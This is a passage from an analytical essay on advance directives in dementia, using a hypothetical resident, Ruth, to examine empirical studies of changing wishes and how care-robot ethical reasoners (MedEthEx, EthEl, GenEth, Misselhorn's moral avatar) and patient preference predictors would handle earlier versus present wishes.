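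Dementia was nearly as common among people who took over answering from their families (46.5%) as among those whose families took over from them (50%), so a diagnosis is a bad reason to stop asking the person. Because the respondent can change, a value profile should also record who gave each answer. If Ruth's file listed privacy as very important in March and unimportant in June, the most likely explanation might be that her son filled in the second form. Researchers have separately tested how well relatives guess patients' choices, in connection with software that predicts those choices.

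### Imagining life with dementia

People writing directives have to decide about a condition they have not experienced, and an experiment in Bonn showed how easily their decisions can shift. *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video* (Volhard, Jessen and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which recruited 278 healthy women aged 19 to 89. The researchers randomly assigned 185 of them to imagine having advanced dementia and 93 to imagine being physically frail and wholly dependent on others, but with a clear mind. Each woman then rated from 0 to 4 how likely she was to want treatment in each of five medical emergencies, which ranged from pneumonia that antibiotics would cure to a coma that required artificial feeding.

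Women who imagined dementia wanted treatment less. The two groups' averages differed by about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.34), a fairly small effect. Of the individual scenarios, only antibiotics for pneumonia (*d* = 0.45) and a feeding tube for someone who could not swallow (*d* = 0.49) produced a significant difference.

The researchers then split the dementia group at random into two halves and showed each a different six-and-a-half-minute film. Both films used footage of the same elderly woman with dementia, taken from one documentary. The first showed her failing at daily tasks while her relatives described what she had lost. The second showed what she could still do. When the women rated the five emergencies again, those who had seen the second film were more willing to accept treatment (*d* = 0.45, confidence interval 0.16 to 0.74). The effect was significant only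 for pneumonia (*d* = 0.54) and for surgery on an aneurysm (*d* = 0.48), the two cases where treatment usually brings full physical recovery. Before the films, the women had on average been undecided about treatment in both cases.

Everyone in the dementia group watched a film, so the study can't show whether the hopeful film raised people's willingness or the bleak one lowered it. The women answered straight afterwards, and the effect may have faded within days. They were also rating imaginary emergencies, not revising actual directives. Their second answers still depended largely on their first, perhaps because they remembered them and wanted to seem consistent, which may have made the films' effect look smaller than it was. Volhard and colleagues describe an earlier trial that had the opposite effect. After watching a film of a woman with dementia who could not communicate, walk or feed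 herself, more viewers preferred comfort care to life-prolonging treatment.

Volhard and colleagues conclude that stereotypes contribute to people's reluctance. The experiment supports the weaker claim that opinions about life with dementia are easy to change. Showing that people predict wrongly would require comparing what they expected with how they later felt, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to describe her feelings in detail. People with other disabilities often adapt better than healthy people expect, so healthy people probably make a similar mistake about dementia. But both films were accurate about the woman in them, and a person deciding about her own future would need to know how common each kind of day is.

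Interviews with people who have dementia are consistent with the experiment. In *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning*, Lemos Dekker and Bolt (2022) found that several of them described their future selves as helpless and insignificant, and that this shaped the care they thought they would want. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* observes that a person's directive does not show what she really wants if she was wrong about the relevant facts. Ruth might not have banned toy animals if she had first seen someone her own age stroking a robot seal without looking foolish. She may also have underestimated how frightening a wash can be to someone who does not understand it.

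### Relatives who have to choose

Lemos Dekker and Bolt combined material from three Dutch studies, one of which involved 18 months of fieldwork. One woman with dementia had said she did not want to go to hospital, but then she fell and broke her hip. Her daughter hesitated, but called an ambulance because she did not want her mother to be in pain. This hardly counts as overriding the earlier wish, since the mother may have been thinking of life-prolonging treatment and not of a broken bone. In another family, the mother had made clear that she did want to go to hospital, and her two daughters still disagreed when the decision had to be made.

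In another case, a nursing home resident refused to eat or drink and wanted to be left alone. His daughters argued that he was mentally incompetent and asked the staff to do something. The staff replied that they had to listen to him "as long as he can indicate what he wants". The daughters thought his diagnosis settled the matter, the staff thought his behaviour did, and neither side mentioned an earlier instruction or the capacity assessment that British law would require.

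People with dementia were ambivalent about making decisions that would bind them later. One man called his decision about nursing homes final, but a case manager reported that people fear a recorded wish will be carried out after they have stopped wanting it. One resident did not want to be resuscitated. Her home marked such wishes with a red sticker on the care folder, and she put off accepting the sticker for three years. Eventually she asked whether anyone would still look after her if she broke a leg. Lemos Dekker and Bolt call this a paradox of control, because writing down a wish can feel like both securing control over the future and giving that control away. Some people preferred to avoid the subject and trust their family or doctors to decide.

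Interviews of this kind cannot establish how common each attitude is, but they show that relatives rarely face a simple choice between a directive and a present wish. Usually they are also trying to work out whether the directive covers the situation, while someone is in pain or a nurse is waiting for an answer.

### Whose wish the public would follow

Experiments can present a direct conflict between a person's earlier and present wishes. In 2020, Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Kevin Tobia proposed studying the question with experiments, in the same journal issue as Walsh's paper on dementia as a transformation. They thought the public's moral intuitions were particularly relevant to health care because ordinary people have to make these decisions. A later experiment by Earp and others described a patient with dementia who lacked decision-making capacity and whose present wish contradicted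 her earlier instructions. Among participants who thought the patient was still her "true self", or who she really is deep down, the overwhelming majority followed the present wish.

Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, then asked whether people would apply the same rule to themselves. They analysed answers from 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51. Each participant read about a patient who, while competent, had said whether doctors should treat a fatal illness if she ever lost substantial cognitive abilities. The patient was the participant, the participant's best friend, or a stranger called Robin. Participants then watched a 30-second nature film, meant to suggest the passing years, and read that the patient was now in her seventies with Alzheimer's disease. She no longer recognised most of her family, had a fatal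 illness, and wanted the opposite of what she had wanted before. The table shows the share of participants who followed her present wish.

| Patient | Once refused treatment, now wants it | Once wanted treatment, now refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |

In every case, most people favoured the present wish, whereas the orthodox view puts advance directives first. But people gave their own earlier wishes more authority than other people's. When the earlier wish was to refuse treatment, 41% would have upheld it for themselves and 22% for a stranger. People answered almost the same way for a best friend as for a stranger.

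Toomey and colleagues suggest that people feel they know their own true selves directly but have to guess at other people's. Their participants were less likely to think that they would still be their true selves with dementia than that a stranger would. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Participants chose their own earlier preference, but the researchers assigned the stranger's at random. Someone who upheld her own refusal may have believed that treatment would be a bad idea regardless of what anyone had said earlier.

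The link with the true self also has more than one possible explanation. Robin's memory loss was the same in every version of the story, but 75% of participants thought that Robin's true self had survived when Robin had become happy and wanted treatment, compared with 59% when Robin was unhappy and refused it. People may be more likely to think that someone's true self has survived when they approve of how the person has changed. If so, their judgement about the true self partly expresses approval of the present wish and is not an independent reason for following it.

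The patients' moods also make the results harder to interpret. To keep the story plausible, the researchers made every patient who now wanted treatment generally happy and every patient who refused it generally depressed. The percentages therefore can't separate the effect of what the patient said from the effect of how she seemed. Insistent wording did make participants somewhat more willing to follow a present wish, so what the patient said had some influence.

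A German survey reported by Volhard and colleagues suggests that earlier wishes may count for a lot. In 2016, carers and health professionals were asked about patients with dementia who had refused treatment in advance and now seemed content. Only about a quarter would have disregarded the refusal, whereas more than three-quarters of the Americans did so for a stranger. The two groups differed in nationality, experience and probably their sense of what the law requires. The Americans were also weighing a remark, because the researchers left out any written document to keep legal worries from affecting the answers. But the German patients only seemed content, while the American ones asked for treatment. Many people may think that a request for treatment is enough to override an advance refusal, but that apparent contentment is not.

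This difference matters for Ruth. Her shove is a refusal, but her pleasure in the seal is only contentment, which seems to carry less weight with carers when a directive contradicts it. However, every scenario involved a life-threatening illness, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to everyday care. People who would follow a directive about antibiotics might think it absurd to enforce one about a toy.

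### Where the findings conflict

Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals are more stable than requests, which is a reason to trust an old refusal more. But the American participants set aside a stranger's earlier refusal more often (78% of the time) than an earlier request (64%). English law is more consistent with Auriemma's finding, since it can make an advance refusal binding but never a request. The participants were probably responding to the prospect of a happy person dying of something curable, and knowing that her refusal had been stable while she was competent would not have reassured them.

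The stability of a wish does not determine its authority. Even if 98% of people kept their views for life as long as they had capacity, most of Toomey's participants could still favor the patient's present wishes without contradicting themselves. A defender of Dworkin could likewise accept that half of all directives were out of date, insist on following the other half, and ask people to renew theirs more often. Majority opinion does not settle the dispute either. Most of the participants were under 42, none had reached old age, and they did not need to have cared for anyone with dementia to take part. They may have recognized something missing from the orthodox view, or they may have been reluctant to disappoint a patient who was asking for help.

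The gap between the two perspectives creates a practical problem whichever is right, because the person who writes a directive is thinking about herself and those who later apply it are thinking about someone else. If the American results hold more widely, some people who expect others to follow their earlier wishes will have carers who sincerely believe those wishes should not be followed. Ruth wrote "even if I complain", so her carers know which of her wishes she wanted them to follow. Most people's instructions contain no such sentence, and the table suggests that their carers cannot work out what they wanted by asking themselves what they would want done for a friend.

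## Ethical reasoners for care robots and what they record about the person

A carer who wonders what Ruth would have wanted can reread her two sentences, ask her daughter, or remember what she was like before the illness. A robot has only its sensor data and what somebody has entered. The best-known designs for ethical reasoners in care record a good deal about a person's health and what she is refusing now, but much less about what she decided years ago. An earlier wish can usually affect the result only if somebody turns it into a number.

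### Pleasure and pulse

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, were among the first to build such programs. With Chris Armen they wrote a utilitarian adviser called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. According to *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024), the user estimated how pleasant or unpleasant each possible action would be for everyone affected, from +2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8). The program then picked the action with the best balance of pleasure over suffering.

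Suppose a carer used Jeremy to decide whether to wash Ruth while she resists. The carer might enter −2 for Ruth with a probability of 0.8, and +1 for her daughter, who is visiting at noon, with a probability of 0.5. The total is (−2 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.5) = −1.1. If leaving Ruth alone scores 0, the program recommends leaving her alone. Her written instruction doesn't affect the result, because Jeremy counts only people's feelings. In Dworkin's terms, it counts experiential interests and leaves out critical ones. It would also leave out any convictions Ruth still has, except where they make her feel better or worse.

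Christopher Cloos's proposed Utilibot, a mobile robot meant to protect its user's health, would gather far more information. The user first fills in a long questionnaire about family illnesses, medicines and habits such as smoking. The robot then monitors pulse, blood pressure, heart rhythm, temperature and blood oxygen to detect an approaching heart attack or stroke. Misselhorn objects that Cloos never asks how this fits with privacy, and that people care about more than their own well-being. Ruth's Utilibot might have a record of her father's stroke but not of her request for a daily wash. But its sensors could help carers understand a present refusal, since a racing pulse may be a sign of fear that they would otherwise miss.

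### Scoring how autonomous a refusal is

The Andersons came to doubt utilitarianism, partly because it deals badly with fairness, and turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross held that people have several duties, each of which binds them unless another outweighs it. He left the weighing to intuition, which a machine lacks, so the Andersons tried to extract a rule from cases on which they thought ethicists agreed.

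They chose a dilemma that health workers often face, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored both options from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (a strong fulfilment) on three duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Misselhorn gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, understands the consequences, and risks only fairly minor complications.

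| Option | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Trying again loses only one point for autonomy because the worker would be persuading the patient, not forcing the medicine down. If the program just added up each row, it would recommend trying again, by 1 to 0. The Andersons' rule gives the opposite result because this refusal is fully autonomous. Anderson and Anderson (2014) report in *GenEth* that they had already proved that no set of fixed weights captures how the duties interact. A weighted sum is therefore too crude, but someone would still have to enter the autonomy scores for a more sophisticated rule.

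The dilemma has 18 possible profiles. The Andersons gave the program four of them with the right answers, and the same four reversed as examples of wrong answers. The program used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a general rule consistent with every example. The resulting rule also produced the accepted answer for the other 14 profiles. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do some harm or forfeit a large benefit. Users of MedEthEx, an advice program for health workers, answer questions about a case, and the program converts the answers into scores, applies the rule and gives the reasons for its advice.

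Getting all 14 right is a modest result, because every profile combines the same three duties in the same dilemma. It shows that a short rule can summarise a set of judgements, but not that the judgements are correct. The Andersons took those judgements from Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* and assumed that bioethicists shared them. The book also defends the earlier decisions of people who have lost capacity, but the program includes none of that defence because the Andersons' dilemma concerned patients who could still decide.

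MedEthEx has no input for when a wish was formed. It requires a judgement of how autonomous the refusal is now, and the Andersons set a demanding standard. A fully autonomous decision is intentional, based on enough understanding of the situation, and reasonably free of both pressure from others and internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medicine or irrational fear. Ruth's shove is not fully autonomous by this standard if she no longer understands what washing is for. If going unwashed would also do her any harm, then under the rule the carer should try again. That is reasonable if trying again means coming back with a warm cloth and a friendly voice.

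The Andersons' list of internal constraints also includes values that are likely to change over time. They may have been thinking of patients in the middle of an upheaval, who might regret a hasty choice. But Ruth was in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease when she wrote her instruction and had good reason to expect her values to change, so the criterion would lower the instruction's score from the start. Six years later her illness is still progressing, so the criterion would lower the score of her shove as well. Because it discounts both wishes, it gives carers no reason to prefer either.

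### A clock that starts when the dose is due

The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds older people to take their medicine and decides when to tell somebody that they haven't. A doctor or nurse enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it (none, some or considerable), and the number of hours until that harm would occur, along with the same details for the benefit of taking it. As the hours pass, the software raises the scores for reminding and later for notifying. Misselhorn points out that this improves on a device that calls the doctor after three refusals, whatever the medicine.

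Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine EthEl working in an assisted living facility. The robot reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. The robot accepts this, because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit, and carries on with its rounds. When it comes back, the doctor's information indicates that he will soon be in a lot of pain. The resident ignores the second reminder, so the robot explains the problem. When he still doesn't agree, it fetches a nurse and doesn't force him to take the medicine.

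Good carers deal with Ruth's washing in much the same way, and EthEl's clock could help a robot decide when to involve them. Suppose a nurse enters that going unwashed will do Ruth considerable harm after 28 days, that the harm builds up evenly, and that the robot should call someone at the halfway point. The robot would then offer a wash every day, accept her refusals, and call a carer on day 14. This sets a time for calling a carer, which a strict rule against unwanted contact does not. But the carer must still decide what to make of Ruth's sentence, and EthEl gives her no information about it. The system records how long a dose is overdue, but not how long ago a person last confirmed a wish. Staff supply all the initial information, so the resident has no influence until he answers a reminder.

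The Andersons built a prototype on Nao, a robot that is about 58 centimetres high and weighs 4.3 kilograms. They believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions. It could bring someone her pills but was hardly big enough to wash her.

Later versions had more duties. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot with seven, including minimising harm, respecting autonomy, staying ready for use and honouring commitments. In a sample set of scores, warning a patient who hasn't complied gets −1 for autonomy, and notifying an overseer gets −2. The lower score makes sense because notifying an overseer brings in someone with power over the patient. Calling a carer is therefore not a neutral option, since Ruth might mind the robot reporting her more than she minds the wash.

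Among these designs, an earlier wish fits most naturally under honouring commitments. For a reminder robot, a commitment is probably a reminder it is due to give. But if the care home told Ruth when she moved in that it would do as she had written, it made her a promise, and Ross counted keeping promises among the basic duties. Washing her would then score well on commitments and badly on present autonomy, so the program would no longer have to combine both wishes in one number. This would only help people whose carers had promised something. It would also change the reason for following the instruction, from Ruth's authority over her own life to the home's duty to keep its word.

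### Ruth's wash under the later rule

Misselhorn reports a rule that the Andersons derived for deciding when a robot should notify someone about missed medicine. It compares two actions by subtracting the scores of one from the scores of the other. A higher harm score means that the action avoids more harm. The rule ranks an action above its alternative if at least one of these conditions holds:

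- its harm score is higher by at least 1;
- its benefit score is higher by at least 3;
- its harm score is no more than 1 lower, its benefit score no more than 3 lower, and its autonomy score no more than 1 lower.

The robot therefore notifies someone if the patient would otherwise come to harm or lose a large benefit. If only a small benefit is at stake, it leaves her alone. The Andersons designed the rule for reminders and notifications and did not propose using it for bodily care. Applying it to a wash is a thought experiment, but it usefully shows how much the robot's decision depends on numbers that the rule takes as given.

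Suppose washing Ruth and stopping are equally harmless, and washing does her 1 point more good. If the programmer scores autonomy by her shove, stopping gets +1 and washing gets −1. Washing then fails all three conditions, because its autonomy score is 2 lower. Stopping meets the third condition, so the robot stops. If the programmer scores autonomy by what she wrote, the autonomy scores swap and the robot washes her. The table shows these results and three variations. Each number is the score for washing minus the score for stopping.

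| Situation | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy scored by her shove | 0 | +1 | −2 | Stop |
| Autonomy scored by her instruction | 0 | +1 | +2 | Wash |
| Shove discounted because of her dementia | 0 | +1 | −1 | Tie |
| Her skin is breaking down | +2 | +1 | −2 or +2 | Wash |
| The wash terrifies her | −2 | +1 | −2 or +2 | Stop |

When Ruth's skin is breaking down or the wash terrifies her, but not both, neither wish affects the result, so someone could program the robot for those mornings without settling the argument between Dworkin and his critics. If both are true, the two harms cancel out, the harm difference returns to 0, and the result again depends on which wish the programmer scored. The rule helps least in this case, which is the one families and care homes find hardest.

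The tie is more worrying because Anderson and Anderson allow the robot to choose freely among actions that tie. That is harmless when the choice is between two reminders, but here it would let the robot go on washing Ruth while she pushes it away. If a programmer gives her shove less weight because she lacks capacity, the autonomy gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, and both actions meet the third condition. Another tie occurs if the programmer scores her shove at full strength and washing avoids exactly 1 point of harm.

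The way such programs learn probably explains the tie. GenEth, the Andersons' tool for working out rules with ethicists, starts by treating all actions as equally good. As the ethicists enter cases, it tightens the conditions just enough to exclude the wrong answers. In one of the Andersons' examples, a driver changes lanes to avoid an object. The right answer is not to take over the car, which scores 2 points higher than taking over on respect for the driver's autonomy. The rule GenEth produces from that single case allows an action to score up to 1 point lower on autonomy, because the case doesn't exclude a gap of 1. The later rule's allowance of 1 point may have arisen in the same way. If so, the solution is to add cases in which a person with dementia refuses and the right answer is to stop.

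The low threshold for harm also works much better for notifying a nurse than for washing someone. A robot that calls a nurse over 1 point of harm may waste ten minutes of the nurse's time, but one that washes Ruth by force over the same point could easily break the English rule that restraint must be necessary and proportionate. A designer could avoid this by replacing "wash anyway" with "call a carer" among the robot's options. Using the same calculation, the robot would then call a carer when Ruth's skin is breaking down.

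The rule works no better for the seal. Suppose taking it away would cause Ruth 1 point of harm and lose her 1 point of benefit, and the programmer bases the autonomy score on her old ban. Keeping the seal meets the first condition and removing it meets the third, so the two options tie. If removing it would cause her 2 points of harm, she keeps it. The scores would not include her reason for banning it, although most of the philosophical argument depends on that reason. Misselhorn criticises the three duties on similar grounds, since they don't separate physical health from mental well-being and have no clear place for dignity, self-esteem or play.

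### Adding the missing entry

GenEth can be made to take an earlier wish into account. Suppose Ruth has a neighbour who also pushes the robot away but never left any instructions. An ethicist might think the robot should try again with Ruth, who asked for this in advance, but accept the neighbour's refusal as final for the day. If both women have the same scores for harm, benefit and present autonomy, GenEth detects a contradiction, because identical cases have received opposite answers. The ethicist must then enter something that distinguishes them, such as a duty to act on earlier decisions. Further cases would establish how to weigh that duty against the others.

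The age of a wish could instead affect its score. Anderson and Anderson call time and probability "meta-features", meaning that they affect a score without being part of the rule. A programmer could let the score for Ruth's instruction fall from 2 to 1 after several years without confirmation. The research on how wishes change supports no particular rate of decline, so any timetable would be arbitrary. Probability seems more useful. A robot that is only 60% sure that a movement of Ruth's arm was a refusal could stop and check.

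The harder problem is that GenEth needs ethicists to agree. The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree, as they do about precedent autonomy. By that standard, a robot should not choose between Ruth's two wishes. But GenEth needs ethicists to agree only on what to do in each case, not on why. A follower of Dworkin and a follower of Dresser could both accept that the robot should stop on an ordinary day, offer again later, and fetch someone when sores appear. They would disagree about what that person should do next, but the robot doesn't have to decide that.

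The evidence that ethicists agree is weak. The Andersons put 28 questions to five ethicists, covering medicine reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program in 123 of 140 responses, or 88%. Excluding the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had already learned from. The ethicists disagreed with it most often about refusals of treatment, the topic closest to Ruth's shove. The Andersons remark that people are less likely to use autonomous systems in this area because it is so sensitive.

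### A moral avatar, for people who can still correct it

Misselhorn rejects any reliance on ethicists. Reasonable people weigh moral considerations differently, so a panel that decided how much privacy or health should matter to an older person would treat her paternalistically. The Andersons have since tried giving some weight to public opinion, but Misselhorn thinks this only adds the majority's view to the experts'. Someone who needs care should decide by her own values how a robot looks after her.

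Misselhorn's alternative is a "moral avatar", a robot that acts as an extension of its user's moral character. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019) describes how to build one, though nobody had yet done so. Researchers would first interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care, then write scenarios in which those values conflict. The scenarios might concern how soon the robot should intervene if the user stops moving, or whether it should send her medical data to a hospital. During training, each user would choose between options, and the software would infer how she ranks the values. Someone who prizes independence and worries little about her health would get a robot that leaves her largely alone. The robot would keep adjusting this value profile based on how she uses it and her comments on its decisions.

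The avatar can record more of what a person once cared about than the other designs can. If Ruth had trained one at 70, it would still hold her answers at 76. But those answers would be about lying still and about medical data, so the software would have to infer from them what to do when she pushes away a washcloth. Dworkin would not count that inference as a decision she made, so a robot with both her profile and her written sentence should give the sentence more weight.

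In both papers Misselhorn restricts the avatar to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired, and who can still make basic decisions about their lives. The safeguards depend on this restriction, because the software will sometimes get a person wrong and the user must be able to notice and correct the mistake. Misselhorn writes that the care-dependent person should choose the values as long as she is cognitively able to, but doesn't explain what should happen to the profile afterwards. Many people who buy such a robot in their seventies will develop dementia while they own it. Someone would then have to delete the profile, leave it unchanged, or let the robot keep learning from reactions that the user can no longer explain.

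Ruth's power to overrule the robot would also become ambiguous. Misselhorn insists that users must be able to override its decisions at any time, and describes this as a way to correct decisions that don't match their profile. A user with capacity can use an override this way, because she can say that the robot has misjudged her. Once Ruth has lost capacity, she may override a decision that does match her profile. If any shove counts as an override, the robot must always obey her present refusal. But if an override counts only when it fits her profile, she loses the safeguard, because the robot decides whether her "no" is genuine.

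Some of Misselhorn's reasons for asking older people directly also weaken the case for relying on an old profile. One is that people value different things at different stages of life, and younger people find it hard to anticipate how their values will change in old age. A woman of 70 with a clear mind may be no better at anticipating life with advanced dementia than a woman of 40 is at anticipating life at 70.

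Misselhorn also discusses adaptive preferences, which people form because their circumstances have taught them to expect little. Some older people feel useless to society and come to believe that they don't deserve certain kinds of care. Misselhorn would use interviews and group discussions to bring this out. Advance instructions can have the same problem. Ruth may have written "by a machine if need be, even if I complain" because she dreaded being a burden on her daughter or the staff. If so, she wrote it because she thought she wasn't worth much trouble, and carers who enforced it would be holding her to that low opinion of herself. A conversation when she wrote it might have revealed this.

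The software could also infer values by watching how a person behaves, but Misselhorn prefers explicit questions, partly because constant observation may violate the privacy some users value. This preference is hard to follow in advanced dementia, when a person may not understand a scenario but can still turn away from a spoon. Observation may then be the only way left to learn anything about her, even though she can't consent to it.

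### Test cases for robots

A care home considering a robot may want to know how the robot settles such conflicts, even if nobody can prove that it settles them correctly. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, found no evidence of ethical reasoning in commercial products. They proposed seven scenarios for testing these products, developed from the literature and from informal conversations with care workers, older patients and families. The scenarios don't come with correct answers. A home that puts privacy first might want different behaviour from one that puts safety first, and either can use the scenarios to see how a robot behaves before buying it.

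In one scenario, a resident tells her monitoring robot not to follow her into the bathroom. The robot could go in anyway or wait outside indefinitely. Ramanayake and Nallur also suggest a more sophisticated version that waits for the length of a normal visit plus one standard deviation, then goes in to check and calls a care worker. How long it waits might depend on her memory and whether she has fallen before. If, for illustration, her visits average 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, the robot would go in after 16 minutes. But if the lengths follow a bell curve, about one ordinary visit in six lasts longer than that. With five visits a day, the robot would walk in on her unnecessarily on most days. It would be better for the robot to knock and ask before going in.

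Another scenario is a small case of precedent autonomy. A patient has not consented to being filmed up close while asleep, so a robot watches from the far side of the room. It detects an unusual movement but can't see well enough to tell whether something is wrong. The patient expressed this wish while awake, and the robot has to apply it while the patient is asleep and can't revise it. Most people would probably want the robot to keep its distance unless there is real danger. The case is easier than Ruth's because the patient isn't asking for anything that conflicts with the earlier wish, and can change the instruction in the morning.

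None of the seven scenarios sets a person's earlier instruction against what she wants now. Ramanayake and Nallur invite others to extend the list, and the bathroom case would need only an earlier instruction added. Suppose the resident once told the home, "If I'm in there for more than ten minutes, come in, whatever I say." Today, after eleven minutes, she shouts at the robot to stay out. A home could run this test, then repeat it with a resident who left no instruction. If the robot behaves identically both times, the earlier wish has no influence on it. A second pair of tests could vary whether she shouts or stays silent, to show whether her present refusal affects what the robot does.

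Such tests can't establish that a robot is ethical, as Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge. A manufacturer could tune a robot to pass the published scenarios and neglect everything else. Buyers would still learn something from the results that they couldn't learn from the phrase "respects autonomy" in a brochure.

### Agreements made before the robot arrives

Ramanayake and Nallur also observe that the right behaviour may change if the robot already has people's consent. Their example is a video call that might show other residents in a common room, but the point applies to most of what a care robot does.

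Ethicists on the European project ACCOMPANY, which worked on robots for older people's homes, reached a similar idea in a different way. They proposed autonomy, independence, enablement, safety and social connectedness as the central values, then asked panels of potential users and carers what to do when these conflicted. The participants tended to put autonomy first, except in some cases involving safety. They favoured persuasion and compromise, and thought any agreement between the user and the robot's provider before the robot entered the home was relevant.

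An agreement would be more useful for Ruth than a general rule that autonomy comes first. But an agreement she made at 70 would itself be an earlier wish, and it would raise the same doubts when she was 76.

One argument in this literature is that a robot may limit an older person's autonomy for a while to protect it in the long term. This works well for a man recovering from a fall. If the robot nags him to walk to the kitchen for his tea instead of fetching it for him, he may keep the ability to live alone. The argument gives much less support to washing Ruth against her will, because she won't regain the capacity that the wash would supposedly protect. At most, a carer could say that an infected sore might put her in hospital, where she would have even less control over her day.

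An agreement about a robot can at least be more precise than what Ruth wrote. While she still had capacity, someone could have asked her about the robot's actual options. If you push it away, should it stop for the day, come back in half an hour, or fetch a person? After how many refused washes should it tell someone, and whom should it tell? Would you rather have a sponge bath from a stranger or a shower from the robot? She might have found some of these questions odd, but she could have answered them more easily than a general question about whether her earlier wishes should override her later ones.

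She could also have tried the robot first. Dresser objects that people write directives about conditions they have never experienced. Nobody can try out advanced dementia, but a person in the early stages of dementia could find out what being washed by a machine is like, including how loud the motor is and whether it hurts her shoulder. An instruction written after a few such washes would deserve more weight than one written after reading a leaflet. If she then found that she hated the machine, she could cross out the instruction while that would still count as changing her mind.

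Ruth's answers would make the programmer's job easier even in places such as England, where they would not be binding. Instead of entering +1 or −1 for Ruth's autonomy, the programmer could store "come back in half an hour, and tell my daughter after a week". The robot could follow that instruction without touching Ruth while she is pushing it away.

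## Models that predict what the person would have wanted

Ruth left two sentences about her future care, which is more than most people leave. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) cite an estimate that only about one in three American adults has completed any advance directive, and they add that many directives are too vague for the decision at hand. Even Ruth's carers have no instruction about whether a man may help her undress, or whether she would prefer a sponge bath to a shower, so they have to guess, as would a robot working from her wishes.

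Relatives usually have to guess what the person would have wanted. To test how well they do this, researchers describe a medical scenario to someone who still has capacity, ask what treatment she would want, and ask her husband or daughter to predict her answer. A 2006 review of these tests found that relatives were right about 68% of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. The patient's own preference matters most in these cases. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing and doubt their decision for a long time afterwards.

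A preference predictor is a statistical or language model that estimates what a person without decision-making capacity would have chosen. Its supporters hope that it will predict those choices more accurately than relatives do, or at least make deciding less of a burden for them.

### From people like her to the person herself

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the first detailed design, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. Researchers would survey a large, representative sample of the public and ask each person what she would want in imaginary medical situations. They would also record her age, gender, education, marital status, religion, general attitudes and relevant experiences. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her characteristics and receive an estimate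 of how likely she was to want a given treatment.

Rid and Wendler described three uses for the estimate. It could inform a discussion between doctors and family. It could serve as a weak default, which stands unless a relative objects, or as a strong default, which stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

Critics objected that this treats a patient as a typical member of her demographic group. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4. It starts with a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers would then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a smaller collection of text written by or about the person, which would make its output more like that text.

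The collection could include emails, health records and social media posts, as well as her answers to questions about imaginary treatments or her choices in a game that makes her trade one thing she values against another. Developers could give the medically relevant material more influence by training the model on it more often. Doctors or relatives would then ask the finished model about the decision they faced, and it would estimate which treatment she would want, how much she would want her family to be involved, and how certain she would be. Misselhorn's moral avatar also infers a person's values, but its user can still correct it, whereas a P4 is used mainly when she no longer can.

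Earp and colleagues illustrate the difference with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. The population-based model might predict that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, while a P4 might predict from S's own writing that she would probably want it to continue. Developers could also combine the two designs by starting with a language model trained on the population surveys and then fine-tuning it on S's emails.

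### Predicting answers the model has not seen

Starke and colleagues built the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best model was 70.6% accurate when the researchers repeatedly trained it on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest.

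Whether 70.6% is impressive depends on how many people wanted CPR. If 65% did, to take an invented figure, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time without using any information about the individual. The same caution applies to the relatives' 68%. Comparing the model with partners is more informative, because both predicted the same people's answers to the same question.

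In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each patient had made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost. GPT-4 saw 28 of the choices and predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. Its accuracy was 53% with five examples, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten. Further examples brought little improvement.

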